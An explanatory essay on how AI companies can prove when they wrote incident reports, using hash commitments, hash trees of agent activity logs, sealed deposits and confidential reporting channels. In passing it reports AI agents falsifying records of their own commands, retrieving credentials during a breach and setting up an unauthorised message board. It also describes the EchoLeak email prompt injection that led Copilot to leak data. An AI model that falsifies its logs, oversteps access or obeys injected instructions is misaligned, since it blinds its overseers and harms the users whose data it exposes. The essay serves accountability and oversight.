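Reports that AI companies file with governments may stay secret for years. If California releases one in 2030, readers will want to know whether the company wrote it in 2027 and whether anyone has changed it since. The company can let them check both by publishing a fingerprint of the report while the text is still secret. It is much harder to check whether the company knew more than it wrote down.

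### Committing to a report

A *commitment* is a published hash that fixes a document's content now and lets others check the document when it comes out. Suppose a company has discovered an incident. It would then:

1. write the report, m, and keep the exact file
2. generate a long random number, r, of 256 bits
3. join the two and hash them together
4. publish the hash, c, with a date, where other people will copy it
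5. release both r and m when the reason for secrecy has passed.

The published hash is

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Anyone can repeat the calculation in the last step. If the result matches c, the company had exactly this report when it published the hash. It can't substitute a kinder version, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same modern hash.

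The random number r stops outsiders from guessing the report. Incident reports tend to follow a form, so a journalist might be able to guess everything except the victim and the date. With 10,000 possible victims and 365 possible dates, a laptop could hash all 3.65 million candidate reports in seconds and find the match. If the hash also covers r, the journalist would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. The company must keep r safe, because without it nobody can check the report against the hash.

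Like a trusted timestamp, a commitment does not show that the text is true or complete. The hash also proves only that the company knew of the incident *by* a certain date, and critics of a late disclosure usually suspect that it knew earlier. A company could learn of an incident, do nothing for three weeks, and then write the report and commit to it. This would be harder if its case-tracking software automatically hashed every new case on the day staff opened it.

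As with timestamps, the company could commit to two contradictory reports and later open only one. A numbered public register would prevent this. Every commitment gets the next number, nobody can delete an entry, and the company must eventually open them all, so both reports would come out.

### Anthropic's ledger

Security researchers have long posted hashes of flaws they could not yet describe, so that they could later prove they had found them. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2026 with flaws found by its Claude models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced a model that was unusually good at finding flaws, but they could say little about most of the flaws because the software's makers had not fixed them yet. They instead published hashes of the reports and attack programs, and promised to replace each hash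 with the document within 135 days of telling the affected party.

The appendix in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists 15 hashes. According to a footnote, the files behind them "could be empty". All 15 were still unopened on 17 July, which was 101 days after the announcement and within the deadline.

Anthropic (2026) says that it added a public ledger in May and that the ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a finding once its details are public, and Anthropic promises there that hashes will never disappear from the ledger. The page's list of hashed fields does not include a random number, but this matters little here because most of the files should contain a technical description that an outsider would have to guess word for word. A short incident form would need a random number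 because its contents would be easier to guess.

The ledger is a useful trial of a public register, although it covers flaws in other people's software rather than incidents that Claude caused. It has three weaknesses that a register of incidents would need to avoid.

The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and, as the company acknowledges, can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the day somebody else first copied it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public mailing list on 23 May, recorded that the dashboard then gave a total of 1,596 reported flaws. This is good independent evidence of the total, but not of any particular hash. The dashboard now also includes a single hash of its underlying data. If people regularly copied that hash into a public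 archive, Anthropic could not change the data afterwards without being detected.

Nothing forces Anthropic to open an entry on time. In June, Patrick Garrity counted ten findings still sealed after the company's 90-day limit (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). The policy allows extensions and exceptions, so the delays may not have broken any promise, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, though anyone could have counted the entries.

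A company may never reveal some entries. About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 the ledger showed as fixed. If the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. This is mostly harmless for software flaws, since a withdrawn finding may be a mistake, a duplicate or an earlier version of another entry. But in a register of incidents, a company could commit to two accounts and withdraw the more damaging one, so someone independent would have to read every withdrawn entry.

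Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the public could not see findings on the dates Anthropic claimed to have revealed them. He could find these problems because the ledger was public, but outsiders can't check California's confidential filings in the same way.

### Hash trees for activity logs

A report is the company's own summary, so an investigator will want to compare it with the *activity log*, the running record of what an agent read and did. The company may refuse to publish the whole log because it contains customers' data and trade secrets, but it can use a *hash tree* to commit to all of it now and reveal a single entry later.

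Take a log with four entries. The company hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

It publishes only the root. To prove later that the third entry belongs to the log, it releases that entry with h₄ and h₁₂. A checker hashes the entry to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₃₄ with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. The other three entries stay secret as long as each includes its own random number.

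Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

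Hash trees already protect the web. Before a browser trusts a site, it checks a certificate confirming that the site's key belongs to its domain name. Companies that issue certificates record them in public logs built as hash trees, and domain owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't order. A short proof shows that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's in the same order, so the log's operator can't change or remove earlier entries unnoticed.

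This works well because the major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging. An AI agent's actions have no such check, so an agent can break into a website whether or not anyone logs the break-in.

Hashing a log cannot show whether anything was left out of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that compares two possible cases. In one, the agent broke no rules. In the other, it did the same things and also broke into a website, but its log omits the break-in. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, so nobody can tell from them which case is real. A single genuine entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it broke none requires a record that would have captured any violation.

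The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain, a simpler relative of the hash tree, caught none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The sample is small enough that a log that caught only 90 per cent of such cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 28 (0.9^28 ≈ 0.05), but the difference between catching none and catching all of them is too large to be luck. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

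The incidents of 2026 suggest this is a practical problem. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands during the attack on Hugging Face. Faithfully hashing those records would have preserved the falsehoods. The wiki's edit history was better evidence because neither OpenAI nor its agents controlled it. A company could get similar evidence by having a cloud provider record its agents' internet traffic.

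### Sealed deposits

In a *sealed deposit*, the company gives the full report to a regulator or court, which records the date and keeps the text secret until an agreed day. Griswold's sealed brief on the Pentagon Papers worked similarly, because the court kept a dated copy.

If a company deposits its report with the regulator instead of publishing only a hash, it can't later refuse to open the report or lose the random number, and the regulator can read the text immediately if lives are at risk. But the regulator must protect a collection of documents that hackers would want to steal, and it may have its own reasons to keep a report secret. The company can guard against later tampering by also publishing a hash of the deposited report.

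The confidential reports that the American state laws require are already close to sealed deposits, but they have no opening date. Legislators could add one, perhaps five years after filing, and have an outside body decide on any extension.

A company can also lock a report with *timelock encryption*, so that it can be opened only with a number due to be published on a chosen date. A group of independent organisations publishes these numbers jointly, so that no single member can release one early. This prevents the company from repeatedly postponing disclosure, but the details would come out even if the flaw still had no repair on that date.

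### Investigators and confidential reports

Outside investigators can ask why a record is missing, which a hash can't reveal. They need the right material, and METR's short visit to OpenAI showed how much depends on the terms of access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers keep the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and tool outputs, along with a history of changes to the system. The incident report would include redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest. In serious cases, they could also get access to the model to try to reproduce what happened.

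One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices left out the details that would show why Copilot followed the instructions. Without the logs, outsiders could not judge whether the repair fixed the cause.

Logs help only if they still exist when someone needs to check them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI found the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, in records of its own test runs. It might never have found the breach if it had deleted those records after 30 days.

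Aviation also relies on reports from people who see something go wrong. In the United States, pilots and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA, the space agency, runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

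A confidential channel could reveal early warnings. If the OpenAI team that noticed an unauthorised message board in May 2026 had told a neutral body, that body could have warned every developer to look for the same behaviour, without naming OpenAI. People notice things that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which human reports, not automated monitors, revealed 38.3 per cent of incidents.

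Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. There are many pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a few details might identify both the company and the employee. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories, each covering enough reports to hide any one of them. This makes the reports safer to publish but less useful to engineers. A confidential report is also weak evidence by itself, since the public can't question its author, and it is mainly useful for helping an investigator decide where to look.

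### Proposals for AI, and the objections

Most recent research proposals would widen what companies must report, especially to *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although other dangerous industries do, and they propose a standard report form. The European Commission's form already has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected by the company, but does not define these dates. Whoever files the report could also be required to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, an idea Sidhu and colleagues take from earlier work. That would have been useful in the Medicare case, where the exact date of discovery is uncertain.

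*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to explain, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security. Their claims would determine what they had to report later. The paper acknowledges that this would give developers a reason to claim as little as possible.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for judging official reporting systems, including whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents. Even a public receipt with just a date and a hash would have shown when the European Commission got OpenAI's report on the German wiki, without revealing the report's contents.

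Companies object to such schemes on three main grounds, of which the cost of keeping logs is the weakest. If each test run took a megabyte, a billion runs would fill a petabyte, which costs roughly $20,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. People's time is scarcer, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider reporting duty would burden both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read every report. Regulators could ask for a short form for near misses and a full investigation only when one looks serious.

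Legal liability is a stronger objection. A dated commitment is excellent evidence that a company knew about a danger, and a victim's lawyer would use it. Cautious lawyers might then advise staff not to write things down, which would be worse than having no register. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose near misses. The protection should cover the report but not the harm, or a company could avoid paying its victims by filing a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation rules, which require reporting and protect the person who reports, as evidence that the two are compatible.

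Secrecy can justify withholding a report's text, but it is a weak reason to withhold a hash, which reveals nothing about the contents. The number of hashes could still be sensitive, because a sudden jump would suggest that something had gone wrong. A company could avoid this by publishing one hash-tree root for its whole case register every day, even when it has added no cases. Fear of exposing commercial secrets has damaged safety agreements before. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which was the treaty at issue in the Sverdlovsk outbreak and still has no system for verifying compliance.

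### Which part of the delay would change?

Some of these measures could shorten a delay, while others would only let people measure it afterwards.

| Measure | Event to discovery | Discovery to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt commitment to the first report | No effect | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Hash tree of activity logs | Helps to expose it, by fixing the event's date | No effect | No effect |
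| Log kept by an outsider | Exposes it, and shortens it if somebody checks the log | Little effect | Little effect |
| Sealed deposit | No effect | Shortens it for the regulator, if there is a deadline | Shortens it, if there is an opening date |
| Outside investigators | Expose it | Expose it | Expose it, if their terms allow |
| Confidential staff reports | Could shorten it | Could shorten it for the regulator | Little effect |

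In the Medicare case, a commitment on 12 August would have given the public firm evidence that OpenAI took 29 days to write to Services Australia. It might also have shown whether the security team already knew that the agent had retrieved credentials, which OpenAI's first email denied. The prospect of this evidence might have made OpenAI write sooner, but neither the hash nor a sealed deposit in California would by itself have warned the agency about the flaw in its website.
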